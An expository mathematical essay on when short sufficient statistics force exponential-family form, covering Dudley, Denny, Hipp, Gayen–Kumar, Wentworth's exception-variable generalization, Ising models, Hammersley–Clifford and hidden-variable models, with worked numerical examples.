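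Izzo fills the space, except for a set of measure zero, with countably many disjoint Cantor sets. He maps the first one-to-one into the line and extends the map continuously to the rest of the space. Next he adjusts the map so that it is one-to-one on the second Cantor set and its values there avoid those on the first. He repeats this for each remaining set without changing the map on earlier sets. The adjustments shrink by half each time, so the maps converge to a continuous function that is one-to-one on the union of the Cantor sets.

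If a summary only has to be measurable, a minimal requirement for probability theory, then its number of components does not measure how much it leaves out. Dudley notes that there is a one-to-one correspondence, measurable in both directions, between any two Euclidean spaces, so a summary with one component can hold anything that a summary with a thousand components can.

### How much smoothness is enough

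Continuity is enough if the likelihood ratios depend on the summary at every sample, not just almost every one. Dudley calls such a summary strongly sufficient. He proves, without using derivatives, that if the densities are positive and continuous on an interval, and a continuous summary with one component is strongly sufficient for two or more observations, then the family is exponential with one term.

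Holding the other observations fixed reduces the problem to two observations and a continuous summary T(x₁, x₂). If φ is a log-likelihood ratio, or a weighted sum of log-likelihood ratios, then φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) depends only on T. If such a φ has the same value at two points y and z, but T(x₀, y) ≠ T(x₀, z), then φ is constant near x₀.

Let v be a point between y and z where φ is at its lowest. (If φ has only a highest point there, reverse the inequalities below.) We can shorten the interval, if necessary, so that T(x₀, v) lies strictly between T(x₀, y) and T(x₀, z). Now move x₀ slightly, to x. By continuity, some w between y and z still satisfies T(x, w) = T(x₀, v), so

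φ(x) + φ(w) = φ(x₀) + φ(v).

Since φ(w) is at least φ(v), φ(x) is at most φ(x₀). Continuity also gives a point u between y and z with T(x₀, u) = T(x, v), so

φ(x) + φ(v) = φ(x₀) + φ(u).

Since φ(u) is at least φ(v), φ(x) is at least φ(x₀). The two values are therefore equal.

Let g be a log-likelihood ratio with g(y) ≠ g(z). The sums g(x₀) + g(y) and g(x₀) + g(z) differ for every x₀, so T(x₀, y) and T(x₀, z) differ too. For any other log-likelihood ratio q, some number c makes q − cg equal at y and z. By the previous step, q − cg is constant near every point, and therefore on the whole interval. So every log-likelihood ratio is a multiple of g plus a constant, which is the one-term exponential form.

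The argument applies the equation to particular pairs such as (x, w), so it would fail if the equation could fail at those pairs. Dudley considers strong sufficiency a reasonable assumption when the likelihood ratios are continuous, but it still excludes some continuous sufficient statistics. Denny's function, for example, is continuous and sufficient for Cauchy observations, but it cannot be strongly sufficient because the Cauchy family is not exponential. Denny's *Cauchy's Equation and Sufficient Statistics on Arcwise Connected Spaces* (1970) studies the equation g(x₁) + g(x₂) = h(f(x₁, x₂)) when it has to hold only almost everywhere. It shows that, on suitable connected spaces, solving this equation is equivalent to characterizing one-parameter exponential families by a real-valued sufficient statistic.

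Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, assumed more regularity in the summary and much less in the densities. His summary has one component and is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point it changes by at most some constant times the change in the data. The distributions need only give probability zero to exactly the sets of zero length on the real line, so their densities can be discontinuous. The family must still be exponential, so Denny's 1964 function cannot be locally Lipschitz.

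For summaries with several components, Dudley also requires bounded derivatives of the densities:

| Theorem | Densities | Summary | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman | Positive and analytic | Continuous, with as many components as parameters | Exponential near each point |
| Dudley, one component | Positive and continuous on an interval | Continuous and strongly sufficient | Exponential with one term |
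| Dudley, k components | Also with bounded, piecewise continuous derivatives | Continuous and strongly sufficient, with k less than n | Exponential with at most k terms |
| Hipp | Positive almost everywhere on the real line | Locally Lipschitz, with one component | Exponential |

Barankin and Maitra (1963) and Brown (1964) obtained exponential families with several parameters from summaries of fixed dimension, and Barndorff-Nielsen and Pedersen studied the same problem in *Sufficient Data Reduction and Exponential Families* (1968). Brown also pointed out that a theorem behind Dynkin's concept of rank does not hold under the conditions Dynkin gave. The result depends on how smooth the densities are, as well as the summary. Dynkin's theorem assumes densities with continuous derivatives, and Denny's *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics* (1969) showed that if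 the densities are only Lipschitz, a family can have a continuous minimal sufficient statistic that discards more than the order of the observations and still not be exponential.

When each observation is a list of numbers, we have to compare the size of the summary with the number of observations, not with the total number of values. Dudley illustrates this with distributions whose density depends only on the first coordinate. Suppose every Cauchy reading comes with a random number that has nothing to do with the parameter. A hundred observations then contain two hundred numbers, but the hundred Cauchy readings are sufficient, so the summary is half the size of the data even though the family is not exponential.

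### Gaps and whole numbers

A code can be perfectly smooth if the support has gaps in it. In another of Dudley's examples, each reading falls in the interval (0, 1) with probability λ and otherwise in (2, 3), and a second parameter θ tilts the density inside each interval in proportion to e^(θx). Suppose two readings are 0.4 and 2.7, with sum 3.1. Two readings from the lower interval would have a sum below 2, and two from the upper interval a sum above 4, so the sum shows that there was one of each. Subtracting 2 for the upper reading leaves 1.1, the total distance of the readings from the left ends of their intervals. The likelihood is

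2.7 and 0.4: λ(1 − λ) · [θ/(e^θ − 1)]² · e^(1.1θ),

so the sum is sufficient for both parameters.

This exponential family has two terms, but the theorem would allow only one for a one-component summary. The proof again fails at the integration step, because no path within the support connects the two intervals. With more intervals, a single sum can replace any number of terms, and for larger samples it is enough to space the intervals further apart.

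With whole-number data there is nothing but gaps. We can code the list 2, 7, 4 as

2² · 3⁷ · 5⁴ = 5,467,500,

and recover it by factorizing. With more primes, the same code works for a list of any length. Requiring smoothness does not exclude it. The logarithm of the code is 2 log 2 + 7 log 3 + 4 log 5 ≈ 15.51, a linear function of the data, and it still takes a different value for every list. So for discrete data, a limit on the dimension of the summary rules nothing out. Strictly speaking, this applies to every recorded measurement, since instruments record a finite number of digits. The classical theorem is about the continuous distributions that we use to model them.

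If only finitely many outcomes are possible, and all of them have positive probability under every parameter value, the family is exponential. For example, the probabilities of the six faces of a die could depend on θ in any way, and the number of times each face came up would still be sufficient. Since the six counts add up to the number of rolls, we need at most five of them.

Andersen studied the discrete problem in 1970. Denny's 1972 theorem replaces the limit on dimension with a condition on which samples a summary may map to the same value. The infinite set of samples on which a summary can discard only the order of the observations is a product set, meaning that it contains every sample formed by choosing each observation from a given set of outcomes. This product set is the same for every sufficient statistic, so no encoding can avoid the result.

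The restriction to a product set is necessary. Suppose the outcomes are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and for θ above zero, an even number x has probability proportional to e^(−θx) and an odd number x has probability proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²). The samples 2, 8, 7 and 4, 6, 7 have the same likelihood function, because only the sum of the even numbers matters. A sample of odd numbers, however, behaves like a Cauchy sample, and we have to keep all of it except the order. Here the product set consists of the samples made up entirely of odd numbers. If we multiply the weight of every odd number by one millionth, nearly every sample consists entirely of even numbers, and their sum and count are sufficient for it. The family is still not exponential. Denny's theorem thus implies that some samples resist compression, but these may be extremely rare.

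Denny's theorem also requires a fixed support. If items carry serial numbers from 1 to an unknown N, and we draw some of them at random with replacement, the support changes with N, and the largest number drawn is sufficient for N.

### Sufficiency for a different likelihood

Gayen and Kumar leave the support and the smoothness conditions alone and change what the summary has to preserve. They start from two criteria used in robust estimation, where the aim is to keep a few wild readings from dominating the result. Statisticians choose the parameter that maximizes the criterion, just as they would maximize the likelihood. The criterion of Jones and colleagues is

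L(θ) = 1/(α − 1) · log[ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ; θ)^(α−1) ] − (1/α) · log ∫ f(x; θ)^α dx,

where α is a positive number other than 1. As α approaches 1, maximizing this criterion becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. At α = 2, the criterion adds up the densities of the readings instead of their logarithms. A reading far out in the tail has a density near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the sum, whereas its log-density would be a large negative number.

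A summary is sufficient for L if it satisfies Koopman's definition with L in place of the log-likelihood. The families with a fixed number of sufficient statistics now have densities of the form

f(x; θ) = Z(θ) · [h(x) + w(θ)·T(x)]^(1/(α−1)).

Gayen and Kumar call them power-law families because their tails often fall off as a power of x. They also arise from maximizing entropies other than Shannon's. Raising the density to the power α − 1 removes the exponent from the bracket. Averaging over the sample then gives a constant times h̄ + w(θ)·T̄, where the bars denote averages, and this sum equals h̄ · [1 + w(θ)·(T̄/h̄)]. In the logarithm, h̄ becomes a separate term that does not depend on θ, so the ratios T̄/h̄ are sufficient.

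Conversely, if all the distributions have the same open support and fewer than n differentiable statistics are sufficient for L, the density must have the power-law form. Gayen and Kumar prove a similar theorem for a criterion due to Basu and colleagues, which uses the average of f^(α−1) without taking its logarithm. The power-law form for this criterion has an added function of θ inside the bracket, and the averages T̄ are sufficient without division by h̄. In regular cases, both sets of statistics are also minimal for their respective criteria.

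These results are consistent with the classical theorem because the summaries do not preserve the ordinary likelihood. For the Student distribution with three degrees of freedom and α = 1/2, L does not distinguish the samples 3, 5, 4, 8, 5 and 3, 4, 4, 7, 7, because they have the same sum and sum of squares. With the scale set so that the density is proportional to (1 + (x − μ)²)⁻², the ordinary likelihood is 1.85 times as high at μ = 5 as at μ = 4 for the first sample, but 6.25 times as high at μ = 4 as at μ = 5 for the second.

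Gayen and Kumar also adapt Fisher's definition, by replacing the actual distribution of the sample with one proportional to e^L. They state the condition that e^L must have a finite integral over all possible samples. In the Student example, e^L decreases only as the inverse fourth power of the distance from the origin, so the integral is infinite for samples of four or more readings. Only the version based on Koopman's definition can therefore be used for the five readings above.

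The Student example does not offer much robustness either. Maximizing L at α = 1/2 sets μ to the sample mean and matches the model's variance to the sample variance, so a single outlier can shift both estimates arbitrarily far. Gayen and Kumar say that the criterion is robust only for α above 1. For a Student distribution with ν degrees of freedom, α must equal (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), which is always below 1.

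## Independent measurements from different instruments

Suppose the laboratory weighs its metal block on three balances. The first has normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 milligram and gives 5, 4, 6, 5 and 5 milligrams above the nominal mass. The second has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 milligrams and gives 3, 8, 7, 2 and 5. The third has Cauchy errors, and its only reading is 9. The eleven readings are independent and all depend on the same unknown excess mass θ, but they do not have the same distribution, so the classical theorem does not apply.

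Write pᵢ(x; θ) for the density of the i-th reading. If that reading has normal errors with standard deviation σᵢ, then apart from a term without θ,

log pᵢ(x; θ) = θ·x/σᵢ² − θ²/2σᵢ².

The data therefore enter through x/σᵢ², and we can add these terms even though the weights differ. The first balance contributes 25 and the second 25/4 = 6.25. The log-likelihood of the ten normal readings is

31.25·θ − 3.125·θ²,

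so the weighted sum 31.25 is sufficient for them. The unweighted total, 50, is not, because raising a reading by 4 milligrams on the second balance changes the likelihood only as much as raising one by 1 milligram on the first.

The Cauchy reading adds −log(1 + (9 − θ)²) to the log-likelihood, and no choice of weight lets us include this reading in the sum. The ten normal readings alone give a maximum likelihood estimate of 5. A Cauchy reading of 6 would move the estimate to 5.16, but the actual reading of 9 moves it only to 5.08, because a reading that far away probably has a large error. An eleventh reading from the first balance would have moved the estimate to 5.14 if it were 6 and to 5.55 if it were 9. We therefore have to keep the Cauchy reading itself, so the summary is the pair (31.25, 9). It would still have two components if there were a thousand normal readings.

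### Exception variables

The first theorem in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* shows that every short summary of independent readings has roughly this structure. If a D-dimensional statistic is sufficient for n independent continuous variables, then their joint density has the form

(1/Z(θ)) · exp( U(θ)·Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) ) · ∏ pᵢ(xᵢ; θ₀) · ∏ pⱼ(xⱼ; θ).

Here the sum and the first product run over the ordinary variables, and the second product runs over a set E of at most D exception variables. U(θ) and each gᵢ(xᵢ) are lists of at most D numbers, θ₀ is a fixed reference value, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The exception variables can depend on θ in any way. Each ordinary variable must have a density of the form

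pᵢ(x; θ) = pᵢ(x; θ₀) · exp( U(θ)·gᵢ(x) − Aᵢ(θ) ).

The function gᵢ can differ between instruments, but U must be the same for all of them. In the example, U(θ) = θ − θ₀ and gᵢ(x) = x/σᵢ² for every reading except the Cauchy one.

Wentworth gives the example of scientists who estimate physical constants from many different experiments. If a smooth three-component summary is sufficient for a hundred such experiments, at least 97 of them must have the exponential form with the same U. If D is as large as n, every variable can be an exception, so the theorem doesn't constrain any of them.

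Requiring all the instruments to share U is a real restriction. Suppose that ten sensors have normal errors with variance 1, but the first measures θ, the second θ², and so on up to θ¹⁰. Each reading belongs to an exponential family, but the log-likelihood contains the terms θx₁, θ²x₂, …, θ¹⁰x₁₀. No power of θ is a linear combination of the others and a constant, so a sufficient statistic must determine all ten readings.

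With data of this kind, a summary can also grow slowly. A commenter asked Wentworth about summaries whose size grows as the logarithm of the sample size, and Wentworth gave the example of measuring a car's wheel size, axle length, number of gears and so on. Occasionally a measurement gives a new kind of information and the summary needs another component, but this becomes rarer as measurements accumulate. In an exact example using the sensors, one reading responds to θ, two respond to θ², four to θ³, and so on. We can add the readings within each group, so 1,023 readings require only ten sums. For identically distributed readings, Koopman's result rules out almost all such growth.

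### The Additive Summary Equation

The proof starts from the fact that we can compute the likelihood curve from any sufficient statistic. Wentworth takes the posterior distribution, divides it by its value at a reference point θ₀, takes logarithms and subtracts the corresponding term for the prior. The division cancels the total probability of the data, whose logarithm is generally not a sum with one term per reading.

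What remains is a sum of curves. Let fᵢ(xᵢ) be the whole curve

θ ↦ log pᵢ(xᵢ; θ) − log pᵢ(xᵢ; θ₀),

which we can think of as a column of numbers with one entry for each θ. If G(x) is a sufficient statistic with D components, some function F must recover the total curve from it:

F(G(x)) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

This is the simplest case of what Wentworth calls the Additive Summary Equation. Its general form is F(G(x)) = Σ fᵢ(x), where the terms fᵢ are known and each may depend on several variables. In a companion post, Wentworth determines whether any F and G solve the equation. His method has four steps, which are easiest to follow when each term depends on a single variable.

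We differentiate both sides with respect to each reading. The derivative of the right side in xⱼ is the column fⱼ′(xⱼ), because xⱼ appears in no other term. The chain rule gives the matrix product (∂F/∂G)(∂G/∂x) on the left. The first factor has D columns, so the product has rank at most D. So at most D of the n columns fⱼ′(xⱼ) are linearly independent at any sample.

**The choice of variables.** Let x⁰ be a sample at which the rank reaches its maximum, r. At x⁰ we can choose r readings whose columns are linearly independent. Let B be the set of these readings and S the r-dimensional space their columns span.

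**The projection.** Now hold the readings in B fixed and change the others in any way. The columns of B stay the same, because each depends only on its own reading. If some other column left S, there would be r + 1 independent columns, which is impossible. So for every reading outside B, the column fⱼ′(xⱼ) lies in S at every value of xⱼ. Let U be a matrix whose columns form a basis of S, and let U† be the matrix that finds the coefficients of a curve in this basis. UU† is then a projection onto S. It leaves every curve in S unchanged, so

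fⱼ′(xⱼ) = U U† fⱼ′(xⱼ).

**The integration.** Integrating from xⱼ⁰ to xⱼ gives

fⱼ(xⱼ) = fⱼ(xⱼ⁰) + U gⱼ(xⱼ), where gⱼ(xⱼ) = U†( fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(xⱼ⁰) ).

Adding these equations for all readings outside B, leaving the terms in B as they are, and taking exponentials gives the theorem, with B as the set of exceptions.

In Wentworth's version, U† involves an integral over θ if θ is continuous. We can avoid the integral by choosing r values of θ at which the values of the r basis curves form an invertible matrix. The values of a curve in S at these r points then determine its coefficients.

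The classical proof also bounds the rank of this matrix, but there any observation can go in any position because all the densities are the same. Here each instrument has its own column, and the argument does not apply to instruments whose columns are in B. For the three balances, a normal reading has the column (θ − θ₀)/σᵢ², which does not depend on the reading. These ten columns are all proportional, but the column of the Cauchy reading is never a multiple of them. The rank is therefore 2 at every sample, and no smooth summary with one component is sufficient. The set B must contain the Cauchy reading and one normal reading, for example the first. That normal reading is therefore an exception in the proof, although it has the same exponential form as the other nine.

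### From 2D back to D

The theorem is a one-way implication. If a D-dimensional summary exists, the density has the stated form. If the density has that form, we can summarize the data by the sum Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) together with the raw values of the exceptions. This summary can have up to 2D components, because the sum has up to D components and there are up to D exceptions. Wentworth confirmed to a commenter that the sum alone is not sufficient in general.

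This difference occurs with the three balances. Their joint density has the form required for D = 1, with one exception and a single function U(θ) = θ − θ₀, but the smallest smooth summary has two components, which is 2D. Wentworth points out that a factor of two hardly matters when n is much larger than D. Because of that factor, however, the form does not determine exactly how short a summary can be.

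The companion post narrows the gap by limiting the number of exceptions and the dimension of U jointly. Wentworth believes that their total need not exceed D. He reduces U to the dimensions that the ordinary variables use, then repeats the construction with a second set B′ that contains as many of those variables as possible. Only variables in both B and B′ can remain exceptions. For the balances, B could contain the first normal reading and the Cauchy reading, and B′ the second normal reading and the Cauchy reading. Only the Cauchy reading is in both, so there is one exception. U has one dimension, so the total is 2, as expected.

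For independent variables Wentworth states the joint limit as a fact, but he leaves the proof as an exercise and advises readers not to attempt it. It follows from a theorem in combinatorics that Richard Rado proved in 1942. Suppose that we have n sets of vectors and want to pick one vector from each so that as many as possible are independent. For any way of setting some of the sets aside, add the number set aside to the dimension of the space that the remaining sets span. Rado's theorem states that the smallest such total equals the largest possible number of independent vectors. Here each set consists of the columns that one reading can produce, so the largest number is the maximum rank r. The readings set aside are the exceptions, and the others determine U. Some choice of exceptions therefore satisfies

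(number of exceptions) + (dimension of U) = r ≤ D.

With this choice, the exceptions and the sum together have exactly r components, and the theorem holds in both directions. A commenter had complained that, unlike with identically distributed data, they could not see the form of the sufficient statistic. This version gives that form for independent readings.

| Readings | Exceptions | Dimension of U | Smallest smooth summary |
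|---|---|---|---|
| Ten normal readings of θ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The same and one Cauchy reading | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The same and four Cauchy readings | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Ten normal readings of θ and four exponential waiting times with mean θ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Normal readings of θ, θ², …, θ¹⁰ | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The waiting times have the exponential form, but with −1/θ in place of θ. We could treat all four as exceptions, for a total of five. Or we could add −1/θ to U, which needs only two sums. If there were only one waiting time, both choices would give a total of two. So whether a variable is an exception can depend on the other variables in the data set as well as on its own distribution.

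For functions that are not sums of this kind, a low rank does not guarantee a short summary. The constant rank theorem gives one near any point around which the rank is constant, but the companion post notes that these local summaries may not fit together. For example, a smooth function can map the plane onto three line segments that meet at a point, like the letter Y. It can be constant except in three separate regions, each of which it maps along one arm, so its matrix of derivatives never has rank above 1. But a continuous summary with one component would have to place all three arms next to the same point or interval on a line, which has only two sides.

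### Repeated readings

Identical distributions remove the exceptions. If D is less than n, at least one variable is not an exception, say the first. Wentworth takes the joint density of x₁ and an exception xᵢ, which is proportional to

exp( U(θ)·g₁(x₁) ) · p₁(x₁; θ₀) · pᵢ(xᵢ; θ).

Swapping the two values must leave the joint density unchanged. If we swap them and integrate over x₁, pᵢ(xᵢ; θ) is proportional to exp(U(θ)·g₁(xᵢ)) · p₁(xᵢ; θ₀), so the supposed exception also has the exponential form. For independent readings, a shorter argument is that identically distributed variables have the same density, so if one has the exponential form, they all do. Wentworth presents the swap as a tool for other symmetric distributions, where the variables need not be independent.

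Repeated readings from the same instrument also help. If each instrument gives more than D readings, at least one reading from each is not an exception, so no reading has to be an exception. On the third balance, a second Cauchy reading would require a third component, and each further reading would require one more.

Wentworth describes his result for identical distributions as strictly stronger than the original theorem "as typically stated", because it applies to a finite set of variables and not just to an infinite stream. He is right about the usual textbook version. A summary limited to D components has fewer components than the data once there are D + 1 observations, so the finite version implies the infinite one. But Koopman's theorem was already a finite version, and Führer finds that Pitman's treatment of several statistics also assumes only that there are fewer statistics than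 observations. The companion post is therefore wrong to call the result stronger than "the original KPD" without adding "as typically stated".

Koopman's theorem and Wentworth's each cover cases the other does not. Wentworth's requires densities to be only differentiable, not analytic, and does not limit the number of parameters. But it requires differentiable summaries, while Koopman's allows any continuous ones.

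Earlier work had also covered observations with differing distributions. Führer reports that Barankin and Maitra (1963) allowed the observations to have different densities as long as these came from a common exponential family, and gave necessary and sufficient conditions. They assumed continuously differentiable statistics, proved the result first near a point and then on a whole region, and recovered Koopman's results as corollaries. Zhuravlev's *Minimum sufficient statistics for a sequence of independent random variables* (1966) also dealt with independent observations. For such data, Wentworth mainly adds an elementary proof with an explicit count of exceptions, in a form that he can extend to interacting variables.

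### Conditions raised in the comments

*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* mentions only continuous, independent variables in its statement of the theorem. A commenter pointed out that the region of positive density also must not vary with the parameter, and gave the uniform distribution on (0, θ) as a counterexample. Wentworth accepted the correction.

The same problem arises when the distributions differ. Suppose three bus lines run every θ, 2θ and 3θ minutes, and someone waits 4, 10 and 9 minutes for them. The waits rule out values of θ up to 4, 5 and 3, so the likelihood is proportional to θ⁻³ for θ above 5 and zero otherwise. The largest of these three values is sufficient, and one number would still be enough for a hundred lines. With D = 1, the theorem would allow only one wait to have a distribution without the exponential form, but all three lack it.

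Each reading's support must be both fixed and an unbroken interval, so that the integration from xⱼ⁰ to xⱼ stays within it. Dudley's example of readings from two separate intervals showed that a fixed support alone is not enough.

Another commenter asked what "dimension" meant in the theorem, given that a measurable one-to-one map can pack any list of real numbers into one. Wentworth replied that he had assumed differentiability, and that the assumption was hidden in the companion post. He thought it could be weakened somewhat. As in the classical proof, F does not have to be differentiable, but Denny's counterexample shows that Lipschitz densities are not enough.

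In the same discussion, Wentworth stated that the limit of 2D assumes one-dimensional variables. If the third balance had returned fifty independent Cauchy readings as a single record, that record would count as one exception but would add fifty numbers to the summary. The companion post avoids this problem by treating each component as a separate variable.

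## Spins on a grid and sparse interactions

The readings from the three balances had different distributions, but none of them influenced another. In the Ising model, which physicists use to describe magnets, the variables do influence each other. Particles sit on a grid, each with a spin of +1 or −1, and each spin interacts only with the spins directly above, below, left and right of it. A configuration s has probability

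P(s; h, J) = exp( h·Σ sᵢ + J·Σ sᵢsⱼ ) / Z(h, J).

The first sum runs over all sites and the second over all pairs of neighbours. The field h favours one sign over the other, and a positive J favours configurations in which neighbours agree. Z(h, J) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take a 3 × 3 grid with rows + + −, + + − and − + +. Six spins are +1 and three are −1, so the first sum is 3. Of the twelve neighbouring pairs, seven agree and five disagree, so the second sum is 2, and the log-likelihood is 3h + 2J − log Z(h, J). The grid with rows − − +, + − + and + + + has the same two sums, so it has the same likelihood for every h and J, although its three −1 spins form one connected group and those of the first grid do not.

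If J is not zero, all nine spins depend on each other, but each spin is independent of the rest given its neighbours. The model is therefore a Markov random field on the grid. For example, the centre of the first grid has three neighbours at +1 and one at −1. Given these four spins, the odds that the centre is +1 rather than −1 are exp(2h + 4J), whatever the corners are.

### From neighbours to clique potentials

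The Ising model is an exponential family by construction, and part of its form follows from the graph alone. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, a joint distribution that gives every configuration positive probability is a Markov random field on a graph exactly when it is a product of clique potentials.

The textbook chapter *Gibbs states* proves this by constructing the potentials. Let π(C) be the probability that the sites in C have spin +1 and all the others have spin −1. For every set C, define

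φ(C) = Σ (−1)^(|C| − |L|) · log π(L),

where the sum runs over all subsets L of C. By the inclusion–exclusion principle, log π(B) is then the sum of φ(C) over all subsets C of B. So far this holds for any positive distribution on any graph. For two sites u and v, the formula gives

φ({u, v}) = log [ π({u, v})·π(∅) / ( π({u})·π({v}) ) ].

This compares the odds that u is +1 when v is +1 with the odds when v is −1, both taken with all other spins at −1. If u and v are not neighbours, the odds are equal and φ({u, v}) is zero. The same cancellation makes φ(C) zero for any larger set C that contains two sites that are not neighbours, so φ can be nonzero only on cliques.

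On a square grid, no three sites are all neighbours of each other, so the cliques are the single sites and the neighbouring pairs. Any function of two spins is a weighted sum of 1, sᵢ, sⱼ and sᵢsⱼ. Every positive Markov random field on the grid therefore has the form

log P(s) = Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ − log Z,

which is the Ising model with a separate parameter for each site and each pair. The logarithms of the clique potentials supply the terms of the exponent, and the sufficient statistics are the spins and the products of neighbouring spins.

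The theorem requires every configuration to have positive probability. An exercise in *Gibbs states* gives a counterexample on a square of four sites with values 0 and 1, where eight of the sixteen configurations have probability 1/8 and the rest have probability zero. We can get eight such configurations by starting with all four sites at 0, switching them to 1 one at a time around the square, and then switching them back to 0 in the same order. The values at two opposite corners always determine one of the other two corners, so those other two are independent given the first two, as the Markov property requires. But each neighbouring pair takes all four combinations of values during the cycle, so its potential would have to be positive for all four. The product of the potentials would then be positive for all sixteen configurations, including the eight with probability zero.

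Only one direction of the theorem fails in this way. A product of clique potentials is a Markov random field even if some potentials are zero, as *A note on Gibbs and Markov random fields* points out.

### Local statistics and shared parameters

A 3 × 3 grid has 512 configurations, so an unrestricted table of probabilities has 511 free parameters. The Markov property reduces these to 21, one for each of the 9 sites and one for each of the 12 neighboring pairs. If all sites share one parameter and all neighboring pairs share another, two remain.

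| Grid | Unrestricted table | One parameter per site and pair | Shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 511 | 21 | 2 |
| 10 × 10 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 280 | 2 |
| 100 × 100 | about 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ | 29,800 | 2 |

All three columns describe exponential families, but this is no restriction, since any family of positive distributions on finitely many outcomes is one. The graph does restrict which statistics can appear in the exponent. Each statistic involves at most two adjacent spins, and flipping one spin changes at most five statistics.

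Sparse interactions with separate parameters give a short summary only when the grid is observed repeatedly. The 21 statistics of a single configuration include all nine spins, so they do not compress it. A thousand independent snapshots contain 9,000 spins, and 21 sums are sufficient for them.

When parameters are shared, two numbers summarize a single snapshot of any size, even without sparsity. Suppose that every pair of N spins interacts with the same strength J. The sum of all the pairwise products is then (M² − N)/2, where M is the sum of the spins, so M alone is sufficient. The number of statistics therefore stays fixed as the grid grows because the parameters are shared, while sparsity makes each statistic local. In the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, the exponential form follows from the existence of a short summary. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem doesn't assume such a summary and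 derives the clique potentials from the graph and the condition that every configuration has positive probability.

### Directed networks

In the greenhouse network, outdoor temperature O and heater setting H both affect indoor temperature I. Suppose that O and H are independent standard normal variables, and that I = aO + bH plus normal noise with variance 1. Apart from terms without a and b, the log-density is

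a·OI + b·HI − ab·OH − (a²/2)·O² − (b²/2)·H².

The model has two parameters, but its exponent has five terms, and no coefficient is a linear combination of the others and a constant. Summarizing data from many greenhouses therefore requires five sums. The coefficients a and b determine the other three. Together the five form a curved two-dimensional surface in five-dimensional space, so statisticians call the model a curved exponential family. The instrument whose standard deviation equals the quantity it measures is a simpler case, with coefficients 1/θ and −1/(2θ²) that lie on a parabola.

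Geiger, Heckerman and colleagues (2001), in *Stratified exponential families*, show that undirected models with no hidden variables have flat parameter spaces if the variables are discrete, jointly normal or a standard mixture of the two. For directed networks, they prove only that the parameter space is smooth. The space can also be flat, as in the chain I → M → G, which implies the same independences as the chain without arrowheads. But when two causes with no arrow between them have a common effect, as here, the independence of the causes is a nonlinear condition on the coefficients.

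A curved family is still an exponential family, because the coefficients η(θ) can be any functions of θ. But a model with few parameters may need a very long summary. Geiger and colleagues class the noisy-or model as a curved family. Suppose a machine has ten possible faults. If fault i is present, it fails to set off the alarm with probability qᵢ, independently of the others. With no faults, the alarm stays silent. We record which faults are present and whether the alarm sounds.

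If the alarm is silent, the log-likelihood gains log qᵢ for each fault present, so ten counts summarize all the silent cases. If it sounds, the log-likelihood gains log(1 − Q), where Q is the product of the qᵢ for the faults present. This function differs for each of the 1,023 possible combinations of faults, so each combination needs its own count, which brings the total to 1,033 counts for a model with ten parameters.

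### Hidden variables

Suppose the pan of a balance sticks in an unknown fraction w of weighings, and sticking adds 4 milligrams to the reading. Apart from this, the errors are normal with variance 1, and the true excess mass is known to be zero. If we can see when the pan sticks, the number of times it sticks is sufficient for w, and the readings add no information about w.

If we can't see the pan, each reading comes from a mixture of two normal distributions, with density

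f(x; w) = (1 − w)·φ(x) + w·φ(x − 4),

where φ is the standard normal density. The likelihood of n readings is, apart from a factor without w, the product of the terms

1 − w + w·exp(4xᵢ − 8).

Two readings of 2 milligrams give the constant likelihood 1, so they carry no information about w. Readings of 1 and 3 milligrams have the same sum, but their likelihood is about 2.5 times as high at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.1. For any sample, the likelihood is a polynomial in w that equals 1 at w = 0, and its roots determine every reading other than those of exactly 2. The minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the entire sorted sample, as with the Cauchy distribution. Hiding one binary variable per reading increases the size of the summary from one number to n, although w is the only unknown parameter.

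The exponential form disappears because we sum the joint density over the hidden variable before taking the logarithm. The logarithm turns products into sums, but it does not simplify a sum of exponentials. Normal variables are an exception. If some variables in a jointly normal network are hidden, the others are still jointly normal, so their means and covariances remain sufficient.

When all the variables are discrete, the observed data have finitely many outcomes, and a table of counts is always sufficient, but it can be huge. For example, in a model doctors might use for diagnosis, a patient either has a disease or doesn't, and twenty symptoms, each present or absent, are independent given the disease. If the disease is observed, 41 counts are enough: one for the disease and two for each symptom, among patients with the disease and among those without it. If the disease is hidden, every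 combination of symptoms contributes a different function to the log-likelihood, and we need 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 counts.

The set of possible distributions is also no longer a smooth surface. Geiger and colleagues show this for models with a hidden class of k values and at least 2k binary features. With two classes and four features, the model has nine parameters, so the set has at most nine dimensions. At the point where each feature is a fair coin in both classes, they find ten independent tangent directions, more than a smooth nine-dimensional surface can have. They call such models stratified exponential families, meaning that the parameter space consists of finitely many smooth pieces of different dimensions that fit together in a regular way. They exclude mixtures of normal distributions, such as the sticking balance, because the observed distributions don't belong to any exponential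 family.

The distinction matters when choosing between models. The Bayesian information criterion penalizes a model in proportion to its number of parameters, and its usual justification applies to flat and curved families. Geiger and colleagues point out that this justification does not cover most discrete models with hidden variables, although researchers had been using the criterion for them.

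### The partition function

To estimate h and J from the two sums of an Ising grid, we have to know the normalizing factor

Z(h, J) = Σ exp( h·Σ sᵢ + J·Σ sᵢsⱼ ),

where the outer sum runs over all configurations. Physicists call it the partition function. Its logarithm is the A(θ) of the exponential family, and the derivatives of log Z are the expected values of the statistics. The maximum likelihood estimate is the pair (h, J) for which these expected values equal the observed ones. A 3 × 3 grid has only 512 terms to add up, but a 10 × 10 grid has about 10³⁰. At a billion terms per second, this would take some 40 trillion years. There are shortcuts for narrow grids, because we can add up the spins one column at a time and keep only one subtotal for each state of the latest column, 1,024 in this case. For most large networks no such shortcut is known.

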